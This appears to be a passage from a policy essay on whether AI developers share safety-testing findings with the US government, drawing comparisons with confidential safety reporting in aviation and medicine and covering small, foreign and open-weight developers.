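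The record of the automated system suggests that companies want something useful in return for sharing information. CAISI's testing offers this, because a developer learns about its own model and can fix what the testers find. A developer gains less from reporting a vulnerability in somebody else's software to GOLD EAGLE, the federal clearinghouse, and might worry more about the consequences. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security official, says the government has given little detail about how it will protect companies that report voluntarily. He expects them to be especially hesitant to report unfixed vulnerabilities.

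To get more voluntary reports, the White House told regulatory agencies on December 7, 2026, four days before the Act was due to expire, to review their policies and encourage companies to share information (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Regulators could promise not to punish companies for what they volunteer, but such promises wouldn't stop a private lawsuit.

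### Confidential reporting in aviation and medicine

Aviation has the best-known scheme for protected safety reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

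The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. It soon concluded that pilots would report more freely to an agency that couldn't punish them, so NASA took over in 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, with a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts may call to ask questions. They then return the strip and remove other details that could identify the person.
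3. NASA adds the anonymous report to a public database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards.
4. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation. But it won't impose a fine or suspend a license if the person reported within ten days, broke the rule by accident and has had no violation in the past five years.

The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than 2 million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. But nobody knows how many reports a less protective scheme would have attracted.

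Denmark comes closer to a before-and-after test. In 2001 it passed a law that made reports by aviation staff confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. In the following year, Denmark's air traffic control company received 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003). But the law also made reporting compulsory and punished people who stayed silent, and the company campaigned to change its staff's attitudes. The figures therefore don't show how much of the increase was due to protection.

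AI developers couldn't simply copy either scheme. NASA receives reports from so many pilots that removing the name from a report usually hides who wrote it. Only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, so a description of a model's abilities might be enough to identify its developer. NASA is also separate from the FAA, while CAISI shares a department with the officials who administer export controls. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly wants to keep their license, whereas an AI company may worry about a lawsuit for hundreds of millions of dollars.

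The FAA's voluntary disclosure program is a closer comparison because it deals with companies. An airline that reports its own violation, stops it immediately and corrects the cause can avoid a fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor then let it fly them on another 1,451 flights before it finished the inspections. A year later, after FAA inspectors had complained to Congress, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and it settled for $7.5 million. Southwest had taken part in the program, but its disclosure did little for passengers until someone enforced the duty to fix the problem.

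Medicine shows both the appeal and the limits of legal protection. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organizations and generally keeps those analyses out of lawsuits, though patients' lawyers can still get the original medical records. In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organization and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. Some of the rest thought it duplicated other safety work. Hospitals were also uncertain about the legal protection, partly because of court decisions such as *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), in which the Florida Supreme Court ruled that the federal act didn't protect incident reports that state law required.

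Besides fearing lawsuits, people sometimes fail to report because they don't realize they should. In 2012 the same inspector general found that hospital staff hadn't entered 86% of the events that harmed patients into their hospitals' reporting systems. In most of those cases, staff didn't think they were supposed to report the event. AI developers may similarly disagree about whether a strange test result is a hazard finding or just a bug. A clear list of what officials want reported might produce more reports than additional confidentiality protection would.

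### What AI developers have done

The leading American developers consulted the government before any statute gave AI testing special protection. OpenAI and Anthropic signed up in 2024, apparently without a binding promise of secrecy, and three more companies followed in May 2026. This is strong evidence against the claim that developers won't take part without a new law.

It is much weaker evidence about candor. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations includes models that were already public, and it doesn't show which findings the companies shared. These developers also had some protection, since Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act already covered many of their secrets. And five large companies with good lawyers may accept a risk that would deter others.

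Developers don't always choose the government that offers the best protection. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute but not from similar American organizations, even though American law gives less protection to the government's own test scores. Anthropic's reasons aren't public, and one decision can't establish a pattern, but this one suggests that confidentiality law was not the main consideration.

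On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret.

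Two rivals with extremely sensitive findings thus trusted the government enough to tell it before the public. But several features of the case made disclosure unusually attractive. The weaknesses were in algorithms that other people had designed, so reporting them didn't mean admitting to defects in the companies' own products. The companies also depend on the same cryptography, and both brought forward their switch to newer standards to the first half of 2027. If either had stayed silent and an attacker had found the same weakness, the damage to its reputation could have been enormous. The 2015 Act was also in force and probably covers a practical weakness in an algorithm, so the episode can't show what developers would do without protection.

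The US government's response may affect how other developers judge the risk. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which publicly confirmed that the discovery was real, according to *The Record*. Both steps are easy to defend on security grounds, but other developers would learn that a disclosure can lead officials to take an interest in a developer's future research and to share what they have learned with an ally.

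A developer that finds a flaw in its own model faces a harder choice. Suppose that two weeks before a planned launch, its tests show that the model can help a novice make a pathogen. The 2015 Act doesn't cover the result, fixing the model may delay the launch, and reporting the result could later help someone sue. The cryptography disclosures are poor evidence of what the developer would tell officials in that situation.

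### Did they come because they trusted the government?

Developers may consult the government mainly because they are afraid to refuse. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. OpenAI then limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication *Lawfare*, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, even though the executive order doesn't create one.

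If a model earned $10 million a day, another invented figure, a 19-day withdrawal like that would cost $190 million. A developer that thought refusing added a 10% chance of the same treatment would count $19 million toward the cost of refusing, nearly as much as the $20 million in the example above. It might therefore attend even if it expected the government to leak some of its secrets.

The order shows that officials can take a model off the market quickly, whether or not its developer has cooperated. It doesn't show that the government punishes refusal, because Anthropic hadn't refused and had worked with CAISI and its predecessor since 2024. The order makes it riskier to offend officials, but also riskier to tell them about a danger that might lead to new controls. In terms of the decision rule, it may have increased both R and L. Developers will probably keep meeting with officials but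 be careful about what they tell them.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements almost two years before the June order, so fear of export controls of that kind can't fully explain why they took part. But refusing carried risks in 2024 too, because President Biden's reporting order was still in effect and the companies had reason to expect further regulation.

Developers also had reasons to consult that involve neither trust nor fear. Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that a company can't obtain. A successful evaluation may reassure customers, and early contact with officials gives a developer some influence over future rules. These all count as benefits in the decision rule and could outweigh a serious risk of exposure. A developer's decision to consult therefore shows only that it expected a net benefit, not how much it trusted the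 government's promises.

Even if legal protection is weak, a developer may not be able to keep its information to itself. CNAS points out that without laws such as the 2015 Act, the executive branch might still demand cooperation from companies, but on less certain legal ground. Without a protected way to report voluntarily, a developer may instead face an informal demand that is hard to refuse and comes with no clear rules on secrecy.

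Comparing what a developer told officials with what it knew at the time would give better evidence of candor. CAISI could check whether the hazards its testers find already appear in the developer's report. An omission wouldn't prove bad faith, since the developer might have missed the hazard, but a pattern of omissions across several models would be hard to explain that way. Officials could also compare how developers report findings that the 2015 Act protects with how they report findings it doesn't. If developers described software flaws in detail but biological risks only vaguely, weak protection would be a plausible cause, though they might also be trying to avoid spreading dangerous instructions.

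### Small and foreign developers

Legal uncertainty costs a small company more relative to its size. If a lawyer charges $200,000 to review a testing agreement, OpenAI can easily afford it, but a start-up with 12 employees might have to delay hiring an engineer. The start-up also has less power to negotiate better terms and less money to survive a lawsuit. Daniel's observation that uncertainty may discourage new organizations from sharing threat information applies especially well to small start-ups.

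On the other hand, a small developer may benefit more from the tests. Anthropic can employ its own specialists in biological weapons, while a start-up might learn about a serious hazard only from CAISI. But some small developers may stay away because the private framework leaves them unsure whom to contact, however well the law protects their information.

A foreign developer may worry most about the American government seeing its model. A Chinese company that gave an unreleased model to CAISI would be showing it to officials who work closely with American intelligence agencies. A stronger FOIA exemption would keep the model from journalists but not from those officials. China's own government might also object. CAISI tests Chinese models after their release instead, and changing American confidentiality law is unlikely to alter that.

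Companies in allied countries have more options. A British developer could go to its own government's institute, which might pass a finding to CAISI with restrictions on how CAISI could use it. If the developer wanted to sell to American customers, it might also consult CAISI directly. That decision would depend partly on whether it trusted the Commerce Department to protect its secrets as carefully as an American rival's.

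### Developers that publish their weights

Open-weight developers have fewer secrets to protect than closed developers, and they can usually leave their training methods out of a test. They therefore gain less from stronger secrecy.

The timing of a hazard finding matters much more to open-weight developers than to closed ones. After launch, a closed developer can still add filters, block accounts or withdraw its model. An open-weight developer can do none of this to copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove safeguards by training the model further.

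That makes consultation before release more valuable to the public, but not necessarily to the developer. When officials find a hazard in a closed model, they might ask for better filters and a short delay. For an open-weight model, filters may not be enough, so they might ask the company not to publish the weights at all. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that publication is worth $50 million to the company through new customers and free improvements from outside programmers. If consultation adds a 10% chance that officials persuade it to cancel, the expected cost is $5 million, even if nothing leaks. Confidentiality rules would not reduce that cost, and any rule that did might let the company publish a model it should have withheld.

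Limits on how courts and regulators may use a report would do more to reassure such a company. But it would still have little reason to come forward if the government's framework didn't cover open models. Officials could give it a reason by inviting open-weight developers to submit models early in training, when a company can still remove dangerous data or retrain the model without missing its launch date.
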